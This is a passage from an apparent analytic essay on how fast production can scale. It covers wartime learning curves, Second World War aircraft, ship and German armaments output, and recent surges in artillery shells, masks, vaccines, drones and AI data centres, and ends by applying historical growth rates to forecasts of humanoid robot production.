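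Learning contributes more when the workforce is growing. If the number of workers grows at a steady rate g, output eventually grows at g/(1−b), which is about 1.5 times g on an 80 percent curve. Learning's share of that growth is b, or 32 percent. This is at the bottom of the range for the share from output per worker in the airframe plants, so extra machinery and the change to heavier aircraft may also have contributed.

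But a learning curve is only a correlation. If an industry grows exponentially, the logarithm of its cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line with time, so statisticians can't easily tell whether costs fell because factories had built more or because outside technology had improved over time. Lower costs can also increase output by attracting more orders.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the war to separate the effect of experience from that of time, since battlefield needs drove demand, and production rose, levelled off and then fell. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed to build each one kept falling. Using cost data for more than 500 products and 152 monthly series on labour, they attribute about half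 of the decline in costs to experience and half to a time trend, though the split varied widely between products.

If the same split applied to a product on an 80 percent curve, doubling cumulative output would by itself reduce hours per unit by only about 11 percent, rather than 20. Without the savings that come with time, the thousandth unit would take about a third of the first unit's hours instead of a ninth. Building the same number of units in half the time should therefore save fewer hours than the ordinary curve implies.

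It is also unclear who learned. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year, and about 40 percent of its workforce was newly hired. Most of these workers did not stay long enough to gain much experience. Scherner and Streb conclude that managers did most of the learning, by improving the production system. At Siebel, another German firm, the number of workers needed for final assembly of a Ju 88 bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943, which the auditor attributed to assembly lines. Scherner and Streb also cite a study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which reached its highest efficiency with mostly inexperienced workers.

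### Liberty ships

The best-known example of wartime learning is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards mass-produced. An influential 1965 study attributed the large fall in labour per ship to the yards' growing experience. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) collected new data from the National Archives on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. His estimates of the learning rate changed when he included the investment data, and he found that the yards had achieved some of their gains by lowering quality. Lafond and colleagues summarize his results more strongly, writing that most of the improvement came from added capital.

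Investment can easily look like learning. Suppose output depends on capital with a weight of 0.3 and on labour with a weight of 0.7. If a yard doubles its equipment per worker, the labour needed for each ship falls to 2^(−0.3), or 81 percent, of what it was. Even if nobody has learned anything, a yard that does this each time it doubles the total number of ships it has built will record almost an 80 percent learning curve.

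The distinction matters for a forecast because someone has to make the equipment. A forecaster who estimates a learning curve without investment data and then adds the effect of new machinery counts the same gain twice. Lower quality causes a similar problem, since a yard can save hours by leaving defects for someone else to repair, and the labour statistics for a ship don't include those repairs.

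Management also seems to have mattered. A 1945 study cited by Lafond and colleagues found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. If experience alone had driven the savings, one would expect yards building the same ship to improve at similar rates.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki tested whether higher demand itself made aircraft plants more productive. The military required each manufacturer to report every month how many hours of direct labour had gone into the last plane it delivered. His data cover 204 combinations of plant and model, drawn from 61 plants and 83 models. He treated each combination as a production line and calculated its total factor productivity, meaning its output relative to the labour and capital it used.

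Comparing lines that had many orders with lines that had few would be misleading, because officials favoured plants they expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki found that productivity was often already rising before a plant's output increased. He therefore needed an *instrument*, something that changed a line's orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He used the total output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants in the country. A plant's efficiency might help it win an order for fighters, but the choice between more fighters and more bombers depended mainly on military strategy.

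In a 2023 draft of the study, Ilzetzki estimated that each extra 1 percent of demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent, up from 0.2 percent in a 2021 presentation. If the relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by 26 percent on the later estimate and by 15 percent on the earlier one. Either way, a plant that doubled its output would still need considerably more labour and capital. In the version published in 2024, Ilzetzki also concludes that demand raised productivity and that the gains were concentrated in plants with tighter capacity constraints.

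According to the 2023 draft, productivity grew 60 to 100 percent faster in the year after an increase in demand at plants that started the war with little spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by adding a shift, but a plant already running its machines around the clock has more to gain from a better method. Busy plants moved about 10 percent of their production hours to feeder plants within six months of an increase in demand, while the others did not outsource more. He also found suggestive evidence that busy plants with high demand were more likely to adopt mass-production methods.

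Commenting on an early version in *Discussion*, Chodorow-Reich (2021) warned that productivity can create a boom, and that both experience and the boom itself can raise productivity. The instrument answers much of this concern for the average plant, but the comparison between busy and less busy plants is weaker. When Ilzetzki controls for plant age, the F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts demand, falls to 3. Economists usually want at least 10. His other comparisons mostly do better, so the finding is plausible but its size is uncertain.

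### Why manufacturing productivity fell

Field found that productivity in manufacturing as a whole went down. He calculates it as:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total. It had risen by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. If Field is right, all of manufacturers' wartime growth after 1941 came from using more labour and capital.

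He blames sudden changes in what factories made, the loss of imports such as rubber, and the hoarding and stoppages that came with shortages. Manufacturers also gave efficiency a low priority, because the military cared much more about getting weapons quickly.

Because factories kept changing products, productivity could rise on individual lines while it fell across the sector. Suppose a plant needs 100 hours to produce a given amount of bombing capacity with its old model. The new model needs 300 hours at first and 150 a year later. Hours fall for each model while the plant is building it, but a year after the change the plant still needs 50 percent more labour than it did with the old model. The new model might eventually need fewer hours than the old one if the war lasts long enough.

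Scherner and Streb report that output per worker at the German firm Heinkel's Oranienburg plant fell by about 25 percent when the plant switched from making wings for the Ju 88 to building the He 177 bomber in 1942–43. The switch was not the only cause, because Heinkel was also replacing its workforce with concentration camp prisoners and had to train them. Firms that kept making the same aircraft or component for several years became steadily more productive.

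Ilzetzki's method would also miss a decline that affected every plant. He measures how much more a production line improved than other lines when demand for its aircraft rose, so a national shortage that hurt all lines equally would cancel out. He also excluded lines that built fewer than 100 aircraft or ran for less than six months. That makes sense for measuring learning, but it removes cases in which a plant had startup costs and gained little from experience. His results are therefore compatible with Field's, although the two seem to conflict.

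Field's wartime figures depend heavily on prices. In 1944 about 40 percent of manufacturing output was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference reflected a better aircraft. Field adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. If munitions prices had ended up 20 percent lower than this adjustment implies, munitions output would have been 25 percent higher than he estimates, and total manufacturing output 10 percent higher. That would cancel nearly all of the decline to 1944.

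Field accepts that the year-to-year wartime figures are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948, two years in which the country was mostly producing for civilians. Productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, which makes a lasting wartime gain unlikely but does not prove that productivity was falling in 1943. Robert Gordon, another economist who studies American growth, remains sceptical of Field's case.

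Using the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production to show that productivity rose would be circular. By 1944, its compilers were estimating more than half of the index from hours worked, assuming that productivity was rising.

People also disagree about how much of the wartime investment remained useful after the war. Field argues that most wartime learning applied to products that factories soon stopped making. *Guns and Ice Cream*, an economist's blog post, counters that companies quickly converted much of the new plant to civilian use. Both could be true, since a factory can reuse a building or a general-purpose lathe for a new product, but not its experience with a particular bomber. Rockoff finds Field's case persuasive but suggests that wartime success may have made engineers and managers more confident about trying new things.

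### Germany's "armament miracle"

German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, according to an index from the office of Albert Speer, who became armament minister in February 1942. Many historians credited Speer's reforms, which cut the number of weapon types and made firms share technical knowledge. But Speer's staff deliberately measured growth from the first two months of 1942, when output was low. The index also left out substantial growth between 1938 and 1940, and after 1942 it probably included repaired aircraft and weapons from occupied countries.

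Scherner and Streb checked this story against the audits of six aircraft firms. Most of the firms had been expanding both their plant and their workforce by more than 10 percent a year. In the late 1930s they had built more plant than they could staff, and they hired workers to fill it once the war began. Later they relied increasingly on foreign workers, many of them forced labourers, and on prisoners. By March 1944 concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of Heinkel's manual workers at Oranienburg. The growth that followed Speer's appointment therefore depended partly on earlier investment and on coerced labour.

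Some of the supposed reforms were also older than Speer's ministry. In May 1942 the government ordered arms makers to switch to fixed-price contracts, which let them keep some of their savings. Their old contracts had covered all their costs plus a percentage, which rewarded them for spending more. Aircraft makers, however, had been working under fixed-price contracts since 1937. In 1938 the aviation ministry had also chosen the Ju 88 as one of its main bombers and told several firms to prepare to build it.

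Most of the fall in the hours needed to build that bomber came before 1942. Three firms needed an average of 100,000 hours per aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office. Junkers needed about 7,000 by the end of its 1942–43 financial year. Output per hour rose about 6.5-fold before Speer and a little over twofold afterwards, although the later figure covers only one firm. The later increase still mattered a great deal because the industry was much larger by then. It would have been enough to double the number of aircraft without any new workers.

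*Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) also concludes that growth was continuous. It finds that investment began before the war and was especially high early in the war, and that learning and outsourcing were the main causes of higher productivity. This evidence covers only aircraft, and Scherner and Streb caution that other arms industries may have developed differently. Speer's reforms could have done more for tanks or ammunition.

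New plants take years to reach full output, as the American ones did, and German firms also needed time to reduce the hours spent on each aircraft, so the results of early investment can look like a sudden miracle. Data that start in early 1942 show output climbing rapidly but leave out most of the spending and learning that made the increase possible. The growth rate from that date would be much too high an estimate for a country that was only starting to build its factories.

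## Production surges since 1945

The United States has fought several wars since 1945 without mobilizing its whole economy, and the weapons it buys today are usually harder to make than those of the 1940s. Its recent production surges, along with those in China, Europe, Ukraine and Russia, test whether production can still grow as fast as it did in the Second World War. Some of these surges were faster than any during that war, but others took four years to match the growth of American aircraft production in 1942, even though they had money and a clear target.

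### Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan

At the start of the Korean War in 1950, American forces relied mainly on weapons and ammunition left over from the Pacific war, according to Cancian and colleagues. These stocks seemed adequate until China intervened and the fighting required far more. In September 1950 Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president put defence orders ahead of others and help pay for new capacity. The case gives little evidence about growth rates. It mainly shows that an army can fight with stored weapons during the lead time its factories need.

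The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led to smaller surges on existing production lines. Output of medium army trucks rose from 2,115 in the 2000 fiscal year to 11,460 in 2007, and output of H-60 helicopters rose from 19 in 2000 to 78 in 2008. The average annual multipliers are about 1.27 for the trucks and 1.19 for the helicopters. Both include a year or more of peace, so they probably understate growth in the busiest years.

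Production of mine-resistant vehicles grew much faster. Roadside bombs were causing up to 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq, and the Army's Humvees had thin armour and flat undersides. Mine-resistant vehicles have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast, but American forces had only a few, for clearing mines. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase. By the Pentagon's count, manufacturers delivered about 80 in June 2007 and more than 1,000 in December, so monthly deliveries doubled in less than two months on average.

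This was possible partly because the designs already existed, some of them foreign, and the vehicles used many commercially available parts. Cancian and colleagues report that the Pentagon also signed contracts with nine suppliers for up to 4,100 vehicles a year each, because none could meet the demand alone. Twelve firms eventually built the vehicles. The Pentagon set very few requirements, tested the vehicles during production, and added radios and other equipment afterwards. Armour steel and heavy tyres were among the scarcest inputs.

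Because of this speed, the army ended up with between 50 and 300 variants and subvariants, by various estimates, which later made repairs and spare parts harder to organize. Production also started from a very low level, as it did for heavy bombers in 1940. Still, going from dozens of vehicles a month to more than a thousand in half a year was an achievement, and much of it came from decisions that removed administrative delay.

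### Masks and vaccines

China made about half the world's face masks before the Covid-19 pandemic and could produce roughly 20 million a day. Its planning agency reported output of 116 million on 29 February 2020, five weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan. Output therefore rose almost sixfold, doubling about every two weeks. The agency also reported a twelvefold rise since 1 February, but most factories were closed for the Lunar New Year on that date, so the sixfold figure is a fairer measure.

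Mask-making machines are small and fairly simple, and companies such as the car maker BYD could install them in their existing buildings. The filter layer was harder to produce. It is a fabric of very fine plastic fibres that only specialised production lines can make, and these lines normally took months to build and install. The state oil company Sinopec said it completed a plant for the fabric in 12 days. Quality suffered in the rush, and in March 2020 the Dutch government recalled some 600,000 imported masks that did not fit or filter properly.

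The American company 3M makes N95 respirators, which filter better than surgical masks and must pass stricter tests. It had kept spare machinery since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and switching it on doubled the company's worldwide output in about two months. In the United States, 3M reported making 22 million respirators a month in January 2020 and 95 million a month by the end of the year. The spare machinery provided the first increase almost immediately, while new production lines took most of the year.

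Vaccines based on messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein, had never reached the market before the pandemic. Moderna made fewer than 100,000 doses of all its experimental products in 2019 and shipped about 807 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses that year. They had earlier halved their 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because they had trouble obtaining raw materials.

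Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine looks like the best evidence that production of even a complicated new product can grow from nothing in a year, although the companies started with existing factories. Pfizer used plants it already owned, and BioNTech bought a working biotechnology factory in Marburg, with its staff, and began producing vaccine there within about six months. They also invested in production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which let them expand capacity during clinical trials. The scarce items were the special fats that enclose the RNA, along with filters and disposable bags. Pfizer also cut the time needed to make and test a batch from 110 days to about 60.

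The vaccine also needed very little RNA. Each Pfizer dose contained 30 millionths of a gram, so 3 billion doses needed about 90 kilograms. A few rooms of equipment could therefore supply a large part of the world, which isn't true of vehicles or shells.

### American artillery shells

Western armies fire 155 mm shells from their standard heavy guns, and Ukraine needed millions of them after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States was making about 14,000 a month. Output rose above 28,000 a month in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. John Reim, the general in charge of ammunition, attributed some of the early growth to the Army's old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, going from one shift a day to three (Defense One, 2025).

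After that, growth nearly stopped. The table sets the Army's goals beside the nearest reported output.

| Date of goal | Goal (shells a month) | Nearest reported output |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | 40,000, summer 2024 to July 2025 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 36,000, March 2026 |
| Mid-2026, after a postponement | 100,000 | 36,000, July 2026 |

An Army spokesman gave the figure of 40,000, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general gave the figure of 36,000, and Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that the Army confirmed it for July 2026. Output may have fallen slightly, or the spokesman may have rounded up. Output grew 2.6-fold from February 2022 to March 2026, which is an annual multiplier of 1.26 and a doubling time of 36 months. Denain and Rivière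 give a higher multiplier, 1.7, for American and European shells together.

To see why output stalled, it helps to know how a shell is made. One plant forges and machines a hollow steel body. A second fills it with explosive, and others make the fuze, the primer and the propellant charge that fires it from the gun. The number of complete rounds can't exceed the smallest of these supplies:

complete rounds = min(bodies, filling capacity, fuzes, primers, propellant charges)

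The inspector general of the Department of War (DoW, a newer name for the Department of Defense) published the investigation as *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the investigation identified steel bodies as the limiting supply. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

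| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The total number of bodies is 10,000 higher than the number of complete rounds. The two Pennsylvania plants together made 36,000 bodies, exactly the number of complete rounds, so the Canadian bodies may not have reached the filling plants yet, or the Army may count them separately. Scranton could no longer raise output by adding shifts and needed better equipment. Problems installing it kept output at less than half the goal.

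Mesquite was the most expensive failure. The Army ordered the plant in November 2022, spent $469 million on it and opened it in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, it had not made one body that met the specifications. New American aircraft plants in the Second World War took an average of 18 months to deliver their first acceptable aircraft.

According to Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, the failure began when the contractor, General Dynamics, proposed to save time by adapting machinery for an older shell, the M107. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier, but the M107 machinery was available immediately. Officials knew the process was unproven and called the plant a "high-risk, high-reward" project. Within seven months the company was missing its milestones. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that General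 Dynamics has since agreed to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the Turkish supplier's equipment.

The Defense One article of June 2025 describes this plant as having the capacity to make 30,000 rounds a month, but it had then been open for a year and had produced nothing usable. A forecaster who relied on announcements would have counted it as a success. Planned or "installed" capacity is therefore poor evidence of growth until a plant produces acceptable products.

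The Army has had more success with plants that fill shells. Its new factory in Camden, Arkansas, will complete 50,000 shells a month when fully operational (U.S. Army, *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*). Another in Kansas opened in April 2026 and should eventually fill 12,000 a month (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). With a modernized plant in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027.

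Altman reads this as a plan to pass 100,000 shells a month by then, but the filling plants also need enough shell bodies. The three older body plants would make 71,000 a month if they all met their goals. The Army's revised plan adds 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. Production would then reach exactly 100,000 a month, more than three years late, and 40,000 a month of filling capacity would sit idle. Officials made a similar mistake in 1942 when they gave shipyards steel the yards could not use. Even if the new plan works, American output will have doubled only once every 29 months since the invasion.

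Firing more shells would also wear out more guns. Only one American arsenal makes large gun barrels. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that the Army is asking other companies whether they could make 10 barrels a month within 36 months. Ukraine's use of a single type of howitzer had created demand for more than 30 barrels a month.

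### European shells

Europe's clearest success is the artillery shell plant that the German arms company Rheinmetall built at Unterlüß. The company counts 15 months of construction, although 18 months passed between the groundbreaking in February 2024 and the opening in August 2025. According to Centrum.cz's *Němci postavili obří továrnu na dělostřelecké granáty za rekordních 15 měsíců*, comparable European projects need at least two years of planning. Rheinmetall planned to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027, so the plant needs about three years from groundbreaking to approach full output, roughly as long as an American aircraft plant in the 1940s.

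The plant's output is also small relative to demand. In 2026 it should average just under 12,000 shells a month, while Ukraine needs an estimated 75,000 to 90,000 a month to hold its defensive lines. Rheinmetall's other new plants are late. Its Lithuanian factory should start in mid-2027, and it has postponed the opening of one in Ukraine from 2026 to 2027, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026).

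France doubled its annual shell production in about four years, from 30,000 in 2022 to 60,000 now, and plans to reach 150,000 in 2029. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the only French company able to forge the hollow shell bodies went into receivership in October 2026, less than three weeks before the government ordered the expansion. The state was discussing a rescue with four possible buyers. A supplier's financial trouble can thus limit production even when demand is strong and the machines already exist.

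Großwald's *Diehl Opens a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach for Nammo's Round* (2026) describes a new German forging line with two presses that began pilot production in October 2026, more than four and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Some targets have also shrunk. In September 2026 Rheinmetall was still aiming to make about 1.5 million shells a year by 2030 (Dow Jones Newswires, *Rheinmetall erhält Großauftrag über Artilleriemunition*, 2026). By late November it had cut the target to about one million (Großwald, *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan*, 2026). It lowered its sales forecast at the same time, so it may have cut the target because it expects fewer orders rather than trouble building the plants.

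Western governments wanted more artillery shells but did not put their economies on a war footing, close car factories or order other industries to give up machine tools. Their slow progress shows what they achieved with limited urgency. A government that gave shells the priority the United States gave bombers in 1942 could probably have increased production faster.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

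Production of small attack drones grew much faster in the same war. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target by watching video from its camera. Denain and Rivière report that production started in small workshops, with no traditional factories, and passed 2 million a year. Ukrainian defence officials said monthly output rose from about 20,000 at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a year later, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

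Russia also reported rapid growth. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones of all types in 2023 and that the country produced more than 1.5 million in 2024. The available figures for Russia's larger long-range attack drones come mostly from Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated production at about 2,700 a month in the autumn of 2025, not counting decoys. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave a figure of roughly 400 a day, or 12,000 a month.

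Output probably did not quadruple in a few months, so the two Ukrainian estimates probably count different models. No independent auditor has checked any of these figures, as one did for the American shell programme. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate their own output, and sometimes their enemy's, and officials often confuse the number of drones built with the number bought or the number that factories could build with more money. Production has clearly grown, since drones have become one of the main weapons on both sides, but the figures are too unreliable to support an exact multiplier.

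A small drone is easy to make because other industries already make the difficult parts. The motors, batteries, cameras and radio parts come largely from Chinese factories that supply hobbyists and consumer electronics. A workshop solders and screws them together, loads the software and tests the drone. It needs benches, hand tools and people with a few weeks' training. Workshops can operate independently, so if one can make 1,000 drones a month, a hundred can make 100,000.

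Shell production can't spread in this way. Forging a body requires a heavy press, and filling it requires a plant with expensive safety measures and plenty of empty land around it. A shell also has to survive the shock of firing. A defective one can burst in the barrel and kill the crew, whereas a pilot whose drone fails can launch another. Armies therefore approve the production process as well as the design, and they don't accept shells from a new or altered plant until they have approved it. Mesquite had a building, machines and a workforce, but never got this approval.

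The drone figures somewhat overstate what the workshops achieved. An FPV drone also needs an explosive charge, and Ukrainian units have often used existing munitions, such as anti-tank grenades, which a count of drones leaves out. Much of the growth also came from diverting motors and batteries that an existing industry was already making for other customers. Drones are also much lighter than artillery shells. An M795 shell weighs about 47 kilograms, so even the disappointing American output of 36,000 a month weighs about 20,000 tonnes a year. Two million drones of 3 kilograms each, warhead included, would weigh 6,000 tonnes.

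Ukraine offers the best comparison of drone and shell production, because the country and the urgency are the same for both. Its workshops increased drone output about tenfold in a year, but in 2026 the shell factory that Rheinmetall planned there was still at least a year from opening. Air attacks on large sites may explain part of the difference, since a hundred workshops are much easier to hide than a forge.

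The Pentagon has tried to apply the same lesson to missiles. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* contrasts advanced missiles, whose makers need several years to add capacity, with cheaper designs meant to be produced at commercial speed. The Pentagon has promised to keep buying some of the advanced missiles for up to seven years. Manufacturers in 1940 wanted similar protection against being left with unneeded factories. So far these are only agreements and targets, so they call for the same caution as Mesquite's 30,000 shells.

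### AI data centres

AI data centre construction, which private companies are paying for, is the largest current surge. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). If they spend that much, the annual multiplier will be 1.77 and the doubling time about 15 months.

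The plans have since grown. Amazon raised its figure to $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its range to $195 billion to $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). The totals include warehouses and other investments that have little to do with AI, especially at Amazon.

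The four companies' growth of 77 percent from a base of $410 billion is unusual because most of the fast surges started with very little. American aircraft output grew faster by value during World War II, but from a base of only $552 million. The companies grew without government orders or finance, which suggests that a strong enough expectation of profit can replace some of what governments did in the 1940s.

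Spending can rise faster than computing capacity, however, because some of the extra money pays for higher prices when buyers compete for scarce parts. Memory chips are the clearest example. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers, said that it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. It also announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand so that it could divert that supply to larger customers. Micron had begun building a new factory in Idaho in 2023 but did not expect the first silicon wafers from it until mid-2027.

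Electricity is the other main shortage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Many developers turned to their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, said in December 2025 that it had sold its output through 2028.

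Data centres can still open quickly where a building and power are available. Elon Musk's company xAI said it set up its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, using an empty appliance factory and mobile gas turbines. Like the mask makers, xAI could convert an existing building and buy finished equipment. The memory and turbine makers could not, because they needed more of their own specialised plant.

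### How the surges compare

The table brings together the cases with usable figures. Doubling times assume steady growth between the two figures.

| Product | Output before and after | Time taken | Doubling time | Already in place | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, China | About 20 million to 116 million a day | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | Mask makers, convertible buildings | Filter fabric, machines |
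| Mine-resistant vehicles, US | About 80 to over 1,000 a month | 6 months | Under 2 months | Designs, commercial parts, several manufacturers | Armour steel, tyres |
| FPV drones, Ukraine (official claims) | 20,000 to 200,000 a month | 12 months | 3.6 months | Chinese parts, workshops | Parts, money, explosives |
| N95 respirators, 3M in the US | 22 million to 95 million a month | 11 months | 5 months | Idle machinery | New production lines |
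| Covid-19 vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech | Almost none to 3 billion doses a year | About 1 year after approval | Not meaningful | Pharmaceutical plants, earlier research | Special fats, filters, batch time; missed first target |
| AI data centres (spending) | $410 billion to $725 billion a year, planned | 1 year | 15 months | Chip and construction industries | Memory chips, power |
| Artillery shells, US | 14,000 to 36,000 a month | 49 months | 36 months | Three body plants, spare shifts | Steel bodies; missed target of 100,000 |
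| Artillery shells, France | 30,000 to 60,000 a year | About 4 years | 4 years | One forge, one main shell plant | Forging, filling and machining |

Manufacturers increased output of simple goods within weeks or months when they had spare capacity or could convert existing plants. Increases took years when they required new presses, explosives plants or chip factories. Several cases included both a fast and a slow increase. 3M and the Scranton plant, for example, each raised output quickly with idle machines or extra shifts, then had to wait for equipment.

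Complexity alone doesn't explain the order of the table. A messenger RNA vaccine is far more complex than an artillery shell, but it needed much less physical plant, and companies could convert factories that already had skilled staff. A forecaster should therefore look at how much specialised equipment the extra output needs and how much of that equipment is already in use elsewhere.

Cancian and colleagues used Pentagon purchasing data to calculate how long American industry would need to replace the existing stock of each major weapon system. The average was 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years at surge rates, so running existing production lines at full capacity helps, but not nearly enough for a long war. Trucks, communications equipment and other systems with civilian equivalents appeared to take less time than purely military ones, while aircraft and space systems took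 much longer. Replacement time is an imperfect measure of production speed because it also depends on how many of each system the services own, but this evidence covers far more than a handful of famous successes.

The fast cases also make surges look faster than they usually are, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Limited urgency explains only some of the slow ones. Unterlüß had money, orders and a strong political incentive to hurry, but its planned rise to full output still extended into a fourth year.

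## From wartime growth rates to a forecast for robots

American bomber output multiplied every year for four years, while American shell output took three years to double. Anyone forecasting robot production has to decide which of these cases apply and how to carry their growth rates over to a different product. Denain and Rivière have made the most developed attempt. They suppose that robots soon become able to do most manual work, which makes demand almost unlimited and removes money as a limit on production. They then ask how many robots the world could build three years later. In their scenario, people run the whole expansion, and robots do not yet help build more robots.

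### Robot production before the shock

The table gives their estimates of world output in 2025 and doubling times based on the trend since 2022. The multipliers follow from the doubling times.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
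| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |

In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027. By then they expect humanoid production to have reached a rate of about 200,000 a year and to be doubling every nine months instead of every six.

Figures for 2026 make that starting point look reasonable. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and expects about 60,000 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). If the world was building 50,000 humanoids a year in the middle of 2026, output has to double every nine months to reach 200,000 a year in 18 months.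 Morgan Stanley has also raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

A stricter definition would lower the starting point. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026). Companies and institutes bought many of these to collect training data. Every forecast below is proportional to the starting figure, so using the stricter count would cut the results by more than half.

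The date of the shock is an assumption and may be too early. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 32 forecasters predicted that commercially available robots will first be able to assemble IKEA furniture on their own in November 2029. A group of 21 gave a 60 percent chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. The groups are small, but their forecasts suggest that a surge in demand on this scale is more likely around 2030 than in 2027. A later surge would start from a larger industry.

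### Three ways to carry over a growth rate

Let m be the annual multiplier for humanoids just before the shock. Doubling every nine months gives m = 2^(12/9), or about 2.52. Let b and a be the multipliers of some historical product before and after its own shock. A forecaster could then do any of the following:

- *Scale the multiplier*, so that humanoid growth rises by the same factor as the product's did: new m = m × a / b
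- *Copy the multiplier*, so that humanoids grow as fast as the product did after its shock: new m = a
- *Scale the doubling time*, so that it shrinks in the same proportion as the product's did: new m = m^(ln a / ln b)

Output after three years is then 200,000 × (new m)³.

Denain and Rivière scale the multiplier. They judge that a shock raised it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, roughly the ratios for Soviet tanks and American fighters. Multiplying 2.52 by these factors gives 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of growth at those rates gives about 9 million and 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million. The next table applies all three methods to each of their cases.

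| Case | m before | m after | Scale the multiplier | Copy the multiplier | Scale the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 36 million | 4.4 million | about 70 billion |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 17 million | 18 million | 16 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 10 million | 1.4 million | 130 million |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1 | 4.65 | 320 million | 20 million | undefined |
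| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 5 million | 0.5 million | 320 million |
| US and European shells | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 million | 1 million | undefined |

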